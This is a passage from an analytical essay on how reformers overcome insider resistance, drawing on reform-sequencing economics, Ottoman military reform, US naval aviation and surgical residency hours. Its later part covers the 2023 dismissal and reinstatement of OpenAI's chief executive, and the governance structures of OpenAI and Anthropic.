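A reformer can try to create supporters before confronting opponents. As governments in eastern Europe were replacing communist economies, the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland studied how to do this. "The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty" (1995) compares introducing several changes at once with introducing them one at a time, when nobody knows how well the changes will work.

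An example with invented numbers gives the idea. A reform has two parts, and the people whose consent the leader needs think it equally likely to gain them 10 or cost them 12. Nobody can undo it once both parts are in place. If the leader introduces everything at once, they expect:

(1/2 × 10) − (1/2 × 12) = −1

They refuse. Suppose instead that the leader introduces one part first. Half a reform works badly and costs them 1, but it reveals how the whole would turn out, and abandoning it at that stage costs another 4. They now expect:

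−1 + (1/2 × 10) − (1/2 × 4) = 2

People agree to start a two-part reform because they can still stop it after the first part. If both parts would reveal equally much about the reform, Dewatripont and Roland recommend beginning with the more popular one. Those who gain from it will want to keep it, and if it works well only with the unpopular part, they have a reason to accept that part too.

An AI developer's board that wants independent testers to have a veto over releases could first give the testers computing power and let product engineers use the testers' tools. If the tools save the engineers work, some engineers may defend the testers when the board adds the veto.

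Gradual reform can also divide opponents. In "Economic Reform and Dynamic Political Constraints" (1992), Dewatripont and Roland showed that a government which controls the agenda can win majority votes for a plan that hurts a majority. People approve a step that spares them because they fear a later vote would treat them worse. Staff who notice this tactic may resist even a harmless first step.

Going slowly is dangerous mainly because it gives opponents time. Supporters can also change their minds about the rest of the plan. In "Winners Take All" (1998), the political scientist Joel Hellman found that in several post-communist countries the people who gained most from early reforms obstructed later ones, because they were profiting from a half-reformed economy. A leader who expects this has a reason to make all the changes at once, if possible.

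Mahmud combined the two approaches. He won over the gunners and clerics gradually and left the step that threatened the Janissaries until last. Selim also moved gradually, but his new army kept growing and alarming its opponents without gaining allies who would fight for it.

### Why incumbents doubt promises of compensation

Leaders can offer to pay those who would lose from a reform, but the promise is hard to enforce, as Acemoglu and Robinson pointed out. The Janissaries had good reason to doubt the government's word. Ustun found that it often paid them years late. In 1797, 797 soldiers at one fortress agreed to give up ten years of back pay in return for some of the rest. After abolishing the corps in 1826, the government said it would go on honouring pay tickets. But when holders came to collect, officials accused them of being Janissaries and persecuted them, and people soon stopped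 coming.

Compensation is more credible if the losers receive it before they give anything up, or if a court will enforce the promise. A company can put a departing manager's severance pay into a contract. Continued influence or a fair share of next year's computing power may matter most to a division head, but these are much harder to guarantee in an enforceable contract. A leader could instead leave the losers enough power to retaliate if the promise is broken. That makes the promise more credible, but the losers could also use that power to attack the reform again.

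### Parallel units and new careers

A reformer who cannot change an existing unit can build a new one beside it. Nobody has to lose a job at first, and the new unit can try methods that the old one would refuse. This was the attraction of Selim's New Order army. But the Janissaries could see a rival growing with its own source of money, and they would gain nothing from its success.

The 1826 plan gave the Janissary corps a share in the new force by recruiting from its companies and offering the recruits promotion on merit. Whether or not Mahmud meant it as a trap, the plan put the officers in a difficult position, because they could either cooperate and give him a trained force or rebel and break an agreement that many of them had just sealed.

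The political scientist Stephen Rosen studied American and British military innovation in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He argued that armed forces change in peacetime when respected senior officers create a route to high command for younger officers who practise a new way of fighting. Without such a route, ambitious officers avoid the new speciality or leave it to get promoted, however good the idea is.

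One of his cases is the aircraft carrier. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921, wanted pilots to have careers inside the navy instead of joining a separate air force. A 1926 law reserved carrier commands for aviators, so captains who wanted one had to learn to fly. Ernest King qualified as a pilot the following year, aged 48, and later commanded the whole navy in the Second World War. By 1949 naval aviators were powerful incumbents themselves, which is partly why the cancellation of one carrier caused such a revolt.

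This method threatens people less than abolishing their posts because it mainly changes who will be promoted in future. But it is slow, as junior officers may need twenty years to reach senior rank. It also works only if some respected senior people already support the change. Rosen thought mavericks and civilian politicians usually achieve little against the officer corps. William Sims looks like an exception because he improved naval gunnery by appealing to President Roosevelt, but he changed how sailors aimed their guns, not the kind of war the navy planned to fight.

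Similarly, a company's new testing department may attract able people at first and then lose them to the product teams if somebody who spends five years testing models for dangers can't rise as far as somebody who spends five years building products.

### Surgical residents and the 80-hour week

A reform may fail lower down in an organisation even when leaders support it. The sociologist Katherine Kellogg studied this after July 2003, when the accreditor of American residency programmes limited residents (doctors in specialist training) to an average of 80 hours of work a week. Surgical residents had often worked more than 100.

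Her article "Operating Room" (2009) compares two teaching hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore, over 15 months. Both faced the same rule, had similar programmes for meeting it, and had directors of surgery who supported the change. Each hospital set up a night team so that junior residents could hand over their patients in the evening and go home. But to do this, a junior resident needed the cooperation of more senior residents, many of whom had worked the long hours themselves and thought that a real surgeon stayed until the work was done.

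Residents at Advent adopted the new system, while those at Bayshore largely did not. Kellogg attributes this to what she calls relational spaces, where reformers at Advent could meet away from colleagues who defended the old hours. These meetings included people from each rank involved in a handover. Junior residents could find out which seniors would support them, and together they could work out who would do which tasks. Reformers at Bayshore had no comparable place to meet.

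A junior resident who wanted to leave on time needed to know that others agreed, as in Kuran's account of hidden opinions. She could not learn this from top managers' approval, and an order to leave on time did not protect her from a senior who would judge her for obeying it.

Kellogg's book *Challenging Operations* (2011) added a third hospital, and only one of the three made the change. In her article "Making the Cut" (2012), she described how defenders of the old hours could break up a coalition of reformers by exploiting status differences among them. So a place to meet may help reformers organise but not be enough to protect them.

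Her design is stronger than most in this field because she watched events as they happened and chose hospitals that were alike in many respects. But the three hospitals may have differed in ways she missed, and surgery has an unusually strict hierarchy. The pressure for change also came from an outside body that could withdraw accreditation, and few company reorganisations have such backing. Her findings cover whether staff carried out the reform but do not settle whether shorter hours made patients safer.

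### How far a few cases can support general conditions

The Ottoman contests of 1807, 1808 and 1826 and Khrushchev's fall are too few cases to show which of the six conditions matter. Six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of those combinations. The conditions also tend to change together. By 1826 Mahmud had loyal gunners, a friendly clergy and weaker notables, so we can't tell which of these he needed.

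The cases are famous partly because they ended dramatically. Reforms leave fewer records when officials quietly withhold funding, or when a cautious leader never proposes them because he expects to lose. If reforms that threaten many factions usually fail in these ways, the open confrontations that historians study are unrepresentative.

Leaders can also lose power for reasons that have little to do with reform. *The Ottoman Empire in the Age of Revolutions* counts about 19 uprisings in Istanbul from the mid-seventeenth to the mid-nineteenth century, although its list starts in 1622. Six of them deposed the sultan, and by its account Selim was the only reformer among those six sultans. Istanbul had a long tradition of deposing rulers, so an uprising might have overthrown Selim even if he had never introduced the New Order.

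Another problem with the evidence from 1826 is that the winners wrote much of it. *Rethinking Vaka-i Hayriye (the Auspicious Event)* (2002) argues that later historians took the accounts of the state's official historians at face value. The official historians had reason to make the Janissaries look useless and the public look enthusiastic, so they may have invented some of the support for Mahmud.

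Differences between empires and companies also limit the lessons. The Janissaries had no rival employer, so they could not threaten to leave as skilled staff can today, and those who lost a fight over reform risked death instead of unemployment.

A few cases can disprove a simple rule more easily than they can establish a general one. Selim's defeat disproves the idea that a reformer with a trained replacement is safe, and the failure of 1808 disproves the idea that moving fast always works. To estimate how much each condition matters, a researcher could instead list every major reorganisation in a group of similar organisations, including those that nobody outside noticed, and record which conditions were present before finding out how each one ended.

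## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman and its reversal

The overthrow of OpenAI's board in November 2023 is better documented than most such cases. On 17 November the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, which they could do without anyone else's permission. Within five days he had his job back, without a court order, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had lost their seats.

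Early accounts relied heavily on anonymous sources. Better evidence emerged because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. He lost before a jury in May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but by then his lawyers had obtained thousands of pages of emails, texts and depositions (sworn interviews before trial). The witnesses were describing events from roughly two or more years earlier, and most had money or a reputation to protect. But they risked prosecution for lying, and lawyers could confront them with what they had written at the time.

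### What the board could do and what it knew

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, but capped what they could earn and left the nonprofit's board in control, according to 中国企业家杂志's account of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. The board could therefore dismiss the chief executive without asking even Microsoft, the largest investor, as Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Microsoft did have a veto over some decisions. According to a June 2019 OpenAI memo that GeekWire found in the court filings, these included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire's examples do not include the choice of chief executive.

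By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever all worked at OpenAI. The three independent directors, who did not, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The independent directors needed Sutskever's vote for a majority. If an ally of Altman's had replaced Sutskever or any of the independent directors, the board would have split three to three.

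*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) contains extracts from Toner's deposition. She testified that the board had tried for months to add an expert on AI safety, considering the alignment researcher Paul Christiano among others, and that Altman delayed and proposed people with start-up experience instead. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave because Quora sold a product that used several companies' models. The directors had already agreed that only a company training competing models would create an unacceptable conflict of interest, and Quora did not train any. Toner came to think that Altman and Brockman wanted D'Angelo out because he had begun to supervise the company more actively.

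The directors also knew little about what the company was doing. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which did not surprise Toner, who was used to the board being poorly informed. Altman replied that the board had discussed a chat product for months and that the launch was only a "research preview" of existing technology, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about it. The directors found out that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund only after other investors asked D'Angelo about it at a dinner. Altman told the jury that he had held the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never taken money from it (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

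In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had nearly complete formal authority over the chief executive but a low E, meaning that it was unlikely to know enough to use that authority well. It got much of its information from the chief executive himself, so the directors needed someone else inside the company to tell them whether he was honest.

### Sutskever's memo

In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because it had not seemed feasible for most of that time. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which a series of departures brought about. At the trial he seemed to describe more active preparation. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board.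 In the deposition, though, he recalled that the independent directors asked him for screenshots only after he had begun discussing Altman with them.

Witnesses also differ on the role of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her. Sutskever said he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She had given him a list of complaints in September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal. It is unclear whether she wanted him removed or only wanted him to change.

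Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". He wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

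Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had checked little of what she told him. The memo said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, whom Sutskever did not ask. Altman and Y Combinator's co-founder, Paul Graham, publicly deny that the firm fired Altman. However, Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?* summarises a New Yorker investigation that found Graham had privately said otherwise. The memo also alleged that Altman had lied about whether OpenAI's lawyer thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever had not spoken to the lawyer and did not know whether the review had taken place. He suggested several colleagues for the directors to interview but did not know whether anybody had interviewed them. He said he had since learned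 "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

But some of the secondhand evidence has held up. Murati later testified that Altman's statement about the lawyers was false. The directors also had evidence that did not come from the memo. McCauley agreed in her deposition that six matters had contributed to the decision, including the GPT-4 Turbo allegation, a test of GPT-4 in India without the required safety review, and the failure to tell the board about ChatGPT. Another was that Altman had falsely quoted McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board, and McCauley knew firsthand what she had said.

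That dispute arose from an article in October 2023 in which Toner criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever had thought the article close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board, though a few weeks later he needed her vote to dismiss Altman.

Altman told the jury that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson, and described his differences with the board as misunderstandings. The jury did not have to decide whether the directors were right about him.

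Sutskever thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced "in board matters". This is consistent with his having considered the removal for a year, because the group that carried it out was new to the idea. He had not often spoken to Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he raised his concerns about Altman, and some of the conduct they objected to had happened only that autumn.

### From the dismissal to the staff letter

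On 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and named Murati interim chief executive, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They told Murati that night. Toner confirmed that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at the two men's personnel files, or consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers, in testimony reported by Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

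The directors told Altman of his dismissal by video call at noon Pacific time the next day and immediately published a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Altman testified that they refused to tell him more and that he warned them a blog post would throw the company into chaos. Murati had telephoned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the call. By that night, Brockman, whom the directors had removed from the board, had resigned as president. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers had also resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would follow.

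Sutskever had not expected the staff's reaction. According to a newspaper account, he thought they would cheer, but he denied this under oath and said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". The complaints he had heard, which came mostly from one colleague, may have misled him. Even if other staff also disliked how Altman behaved, his sudden removal could still have alarmed them.

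The directors needed Murati to reassure the staff, and she did not do it. Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" and showed no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. According to Toner, Murati said she would serve only if the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought Murati's support would have made it legitimate, and said that Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Murati said the board's process was neither trustworthy nor transparent, and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The two women largely agree about what Murati did, but disagree about whether she was abandoning a decision she had helped to bring about or saving the company from directors who had made that decision badly.

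Over the weekend the directors talked to Altman about returning while they looked for alternatives. Sutskever recalled that at one meeting, executives said OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that these were not among them. Although Toner's remark sounds reckless as a plan for running a company, the directors owed their first duty to the nonprofit's aim that advanced AI should benefit humanity, and a company can in principle become an obstacle to that aim.

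On Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday, the board also discussed merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach, but he remembered a call in which Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited and mentioned practical obstacles. He said he was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner disputes his account, but she testified that the board had discussed a merger and the possibility of Dario Amodei as chief executive, which she thought worth considering "among our set of difficult options". The talks ended very quickly. A merger would have needed Microsoft's consent if the veto described in the 2019 memo still applied.

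On Sunday the board announced that it stood by its decision. Murati refused to sign the statement and was trying to bring Altman back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Murati told Altman in a text that the directors had explained all their reasons to her and that they did not care if everyone quit.

### Microsoft's offer and the number of signatures

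Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman on Saturday morning that he had an idea. By the evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Late on Sunday Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire them.

Nadella testified that he offered to hire everybody at OpenAI because employees were planning to leave together, and he did not want them to start a new company or join a competitor. According to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), he said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". Scott's message about the horde of employees supports his account of the timing, since it described threats that began before the offer. But an offer to hire everybody seems unlikely to strengthen the board's control over them. Nadella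 could have sincerely wanted OpenAI to survive and still have made it much harder for the directors to resist Altman's return.

On Monday 20 November the staff sent the board a letter, signed first by Murati, threatening to resign and join the Microsoft subsidiary. They wrote that the way the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board had undermined the company's mission. They also complained that the directors had replaced Murati within two days.

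The usual count of signatories is 738 of about 770 employees, or 96 per cent. Field gives more than 750, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), reporting a Bloomberg story, gives more than 700 of about 770. The numbers probably differ because people kept signing after journalists began to count. The figure of 738 is reasonable, though it may not be the final total. On any of these counts, at least nine in ten employees signed, some presumably because nearly everyone around them had.

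Sutskever signed as well. He called it a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, and said he believed the company would otherwise be destroyed, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Altman and Brockman were no longer directors, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had three of the four votes, but they had lost the support of the only director who worked at the company.

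### The settlement

The directors gave way on Tuesday 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed on a new three-member board with Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat until 2024. The departing directors secured one condition, an independent inquiry into Altman's conduct.

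Texts from that day show how much influence Microsoft had without a board seat or vote. Altman asked its executives about possible directors. They opposed Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Nadella testified that he had objected to her and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was too unpredictable, but Altman accepted Summers. According to GeekWire, Nadella said that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions.

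That was legally correct. Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one, so the directors used their formal authority to the end. Musk claims in his complaint, reproduced by HackerNoon, that Microsoft and Altman forced them out. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Both accounts could be right, because Microsoft had already made an offer and did not need to demand anything.

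The inquiry did little to settle the facts. McCauley had doubted that Taylor could be impartial because Altman had proposed him for the board earlier that year and, as she remembered it, Taylor had mentioned his long connection with Altman. Taylor and Summers hired a law firm, which interviewed Sutskever. The inquiry cleared Altman to stay in his post, but the lawyers gave their findings orally and nobody published a written report. Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board*.

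### Four explanations for the reversal

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' money | Staff held shares worth billions and were waiting to sell some of them | Sutskever risked a stake of about $4 billion by voting to dismiss Altman |
| Loyalty and fear of collapse | Senior researchers resigned on the first night; Murati and Sutskever both said they feared for the company | Both had serious complaints about Altman, so signing did not require loyalty to him |
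| The board's refusal to give reasons | Staff, investors and Altman himself heard only a vague statement; the letter attacked the process | Murati and Sutskever knew the reasons and still wanted him back |
| Microsoft's outside offer | Toner testified that it made the threat to leave more credible; the board gave way two days later | Staff were threatening to leave before it; Sutskever said he was largely unaware of it when he changed sides |

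OpenAI's employees had considerable money at stake. When the board dismissed Altman, the company was arranging for outside investors to buy employees' shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion. Employees who expected to sell might reasonably have feared that the buyers would withdraw if Altman left. In texts about moving the staff to Microsoft, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. The lower figure averages more than $32 million for each of 770 employees, although senior people presumably held far more than junior ones.

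Money explains the employees' wish to have Altman back better than it explains their threat to leave. An employee who left OpenAI could lose shares she had not yet fully earned, unless her new employer replaced them. Microsoft was prepared to do that, but the sums appear in private messages, and it isn't clear how many people knew about them when they signed. Because 96 per cent of the staff signed, the signatories must also have included recent recruits who had little to lose. Sutskever said he had not been worried about his own shares. He had an obvious reason to say so, but he had already put them at risk when he voted to dismiss Altman.

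Some people were clearly loyal to Altman. Pachocki resigned before Microsoft had made any public offer, and hundreds of employees posted hearts online to support Altman's return. Employees who felt no such loyalty could still threaten to leave because they feared the company would collapse. OpenAI was in danger mainly because its staff might leave, so each person who threatened to go gave the others more reason to expect a collapse. Murati could therefore be right on Monday that only Altman's return would save OpenAI, even if that had not been true on Friday morning.

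The directors' silence meant that the staff heard only one side of the story. Altman's supporters could say that a few outsiders had wrecked the company over nothing, and nobody with authority answered them in detail. Nadella, whose company had invested $13 billion, testified that he never got a specific explanation either and suspected jealousy or poor communication. The directors may have had no easy way to explain themselves, because most of the screenshots came from Murati, and publishing them would have identified her as the source while she was distancing herself from the decision.

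### Which explanation the reversal required

Toner gave the most direct evidence of why the directors yielded. She testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" and made the threats to leave significantly more credible, which gave Altman much more leverage. Her testimony suited Musk's case against Microsoft, and blaming a huge company is more comfortable for a former director than blaming her own mistakes. But the order of events supports her. The directors had negotiated with Altman before the offer and still appointed somebody else, then gave in two days after it. However, the staff letter came within hours of the offer, so the timing doesn't establish how much each contributed.

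In terms of the exit test, Microsoft's offer may have made the threats more effective as well as more credible, because it made the departures a worse outcome for the directors. If the staff had scattered among rival companies, OpenAI's work would have slowed down, which a director worried about the dangers of AI might have accepted. If they had all moved to Microsoft, they could have continued the same work at a company with no obligation to the nonprofit. The directors would then have lost OpenAI and gained nothing for safety. Toner's phrase about the best way to pursue the nonprofit's mission fits this reading, though she may have meant something simpler.

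The staff needed somewhere to go, and Microsoft was not the only option. Murati worried about losing researchers to Google and to Musk. Altman and Brockman could also have founded a company, and Nadella testified that people were already talking about it. Such a company would have needed money and a great deal of computing power, and each researcher would have had to decide whether to trust it. Microsoft could promise jobs to everybody at once. Without its offer, the directors might still have lost, but probably more slowly and with more staff staying.

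The directors did not publish examples of the conduct they objected to, which probably explains why almost every employee signed the letter threatening to leave. If they had published them, some employees might have hesitated, and a letter with 400 signatures would have left enough people to keep the company running. Money and loyalty are harder to separate, because many signers probably had both motives.

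### The case for the staff and the case for the directors

Staff could believe they were protecting OpenAI without admiring Altman. By Monday they had seen the directors explain the dismissal in one sentence and change the chief executive twice in about two days. Those who knew more had further reasons for alarm. The directors had not heard from the accused or checked much of the memo, and within a day or so of the dismissal they had considered handing the company to a competitor. Nadella called the episode "amateur city". People who doubt that a board can run an organisation safely may reasonably refuse to work under it, even if they suspect it is right about the chief executive.

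The letter was also a fairly restrained way to resist, because its signatories stated a condition and stayed in their jobs while the board considered it. If they had left instead, the nonprofit would have had very little to govern.

The case for the directors is that the nonprofit could control the company only if its board could find out what the company was doing, and they had come to believe that Altman misled them. Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all later testified under oath that he had been dishonest or deceptive. Murati complained that he told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The four witnesses were not fully independent, since much of what the directors heard came through Murati and Sutskever. But a board can dismiss a chief executive because it no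 longer trusts him, without proof of a crime.

The directors also had a reason to keep their plan secret. Altman had already tried to move D'Angelo off the board, and by McCauley's account he had misquoted her to get rid of Toner. If he had learned of the plan, he could have rallied the staff and Microsoft before the vote, as he did within days after it. The staff were right that the directors had handled the dismissal badly, but it does not follow that he should have stayed, and most of the staff had not seen the evidence.

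### Whether a better-prepared board would have won

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued after reading Sutskever's deposition that the dismissal would have worked if the directors had given their reasons from the start and carried it out competently. He thinks it failed because they stayed silent and Murati refused to support them. He also thinks she could have become the permanent chief executive.

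More preparation would have helped the directors, but most of the steps they could have taken carried a risk. They could have interviewed the colleagues Sutskever suggested and then published a short list of incidents that did not depend on a single informant, although each interview would have made a leak more likely. They could have warned Nadella a few days before the dismissal. He said that hiring OpenAI's staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", so he might have backed a credible successor who could keep the company together, but he might equally have called Altman to warn him. The directors could also have asked the buyers of employees' shares whether the sale would go ahead without Altman. If the buyers had said yes, the staff would have had one less thing to fear.

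Secrecy protected the directors until the vote by giving Altman no time to organise against them, an advantage Selim III never had with the Janissaries. But it also kept them from testing their evidence and finding allies, so on 17 November they had little more than a signed document. The board may have been too divided for a longer preparation. To appoint a new director first, they would have needed the consent of at least one of the people they were thinking of removing, or of Sutskever before he had committed himself.

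OpenAI would have lost some of its best researchers even if the board had handled the dismissal well. Pachocki and Brockman left within hours, and a list of Altman's alleged lies might not have persuaded them to stay. The evidence that Murati and Sutskever changed sides despite knowing the reasons for the dismissal also counts against Mowshowitz's view, though less than it first appears to. Both said they changed sides because the company was falling apart, and they might not have done so if fewer people had been threatening to leave.

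The directors would probably have had a fair chance of making the dismissal last with a successor willing to defend it, and little chance without one. Before signing anything, they could have asked Murati to tell the staff what she had told Sutskever. If she had refused, they would have known they needed someone else.

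## Whether charters, trusts and special shares can hold against insiders

OpenAI's directors had an undisputed right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back as chief executive within a week. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since rewritten the legal documents that determine who controls them. At each company, some people could still lawfully undo the new arrangement, leave it unused or make it too damaging to use.

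### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its operating company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business itself. The nonprofit that controlled the company would receive shares and spend its wealth on charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI argued that it needed far more money than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

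OpenAI's board and chief executive both backed the plan, so the obstacles had to come from elsewhere. A charity's directors may not treat its assets as their own, and state attorneys general enforce that rule. Delaware's attorney general had authority because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and California's had authority because the nonprofit operates there.

In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit staff. In Cyert and March's terms, the restructuring plan would cancel a policy commitment. As former employees, the twelve could not threaten to quit. Some of them also signed an open letter that month asking the two attorneys general to stop the plan.

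On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It attributed the change to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of the attorneys general. The former employees may have helped persuade the attorneys general, but only the attorneys general could have sued on the public's behalf to protect the charity's assets.

Investors still got much of what they wanted, as the restructuring of October 2025 replaced their capped profits with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, while employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation controls the company through its right to appoint the directors, since its shares alone would not give it control. Delaware's attorney general also secured a term requiring the company's directors to consider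 only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on safety and security.

### Who can go to court

Musk wanted a court to go further than the attorneys general had and find that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He lost on 18 May 2026 because he had filed too late, so no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke a binding promise to its early donors. A donor to another developer could still raise a similar question by suing promptly. The attorneys general remain the main outside enforcers at OpenAI, and they accepted the 2025 terms.

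A public benefit corporation's duty is harder to enforce than charity law, because Delaware law does not let members of the public sue directors who neglect it. Only shareholders can sue, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that value, a shareholder would need a stake of about $26 billion to sue if the company were unlisted, but because it is listed, $2 million is enough. Winning would still be difficult, because directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject.

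### How secure the Foundation's control is

The OpenAI Foundation's directors can replace the company's board, but the two boards overlap so much that they would mostly be dismissing themselves. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than the 2023 directors were. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that they are unlikely to do anything drastic soon, but that an arrangement has to work for their successors too. Altman had a say in the 2023 appointments but did not make them, so the article overstates his role when it describes the current board as his own selection.

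Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 terms if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. OpenAI may go public as early as 2027. The attorneys general are elected, so those who decide on the request may not be the ones who negotiated the terms, and they would be under pressure from a company with a lot of money at stake. Fried is less troubled that OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

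### Anthropic's trust and its board majority

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board through a single Class T share. The share carries no right to profits and no vote on other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share offering.

Anthropic's trust has the right to fill most of the board's seats, but it has not always had a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that directors chosen by the trust first became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to a LessWrong post by loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust had the right to fill the seat, but the vacancy left it with three of the six directors. Under the charter in force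 at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

The trust has less control over one of its seats than over the others. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated summary of news reports, the trust directly elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, reported that Anthropic had put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, using an exemption from the usual stock-exchange rule that its members be independent.

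If the summary is right, the trust can count on only three of seven votes. Suppose the trustees want to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the three directors chosen by shareholders support him. The seventh director would then have the deciding vote. If that director sides with Amodei, the trust cannot appoint a replacement for the director unless a committee that includes Amodei's sister agrees.

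Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Four of the five seats were filled in late October 2026, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. Trustees without much technical knowledge may have to rely on the people they oversee, which in Aghion and Tirole's model means a low E, the probability that those with formal authority are informed. The charter gives the trustees some help because, as loops points out, it requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else.

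### The founders' share

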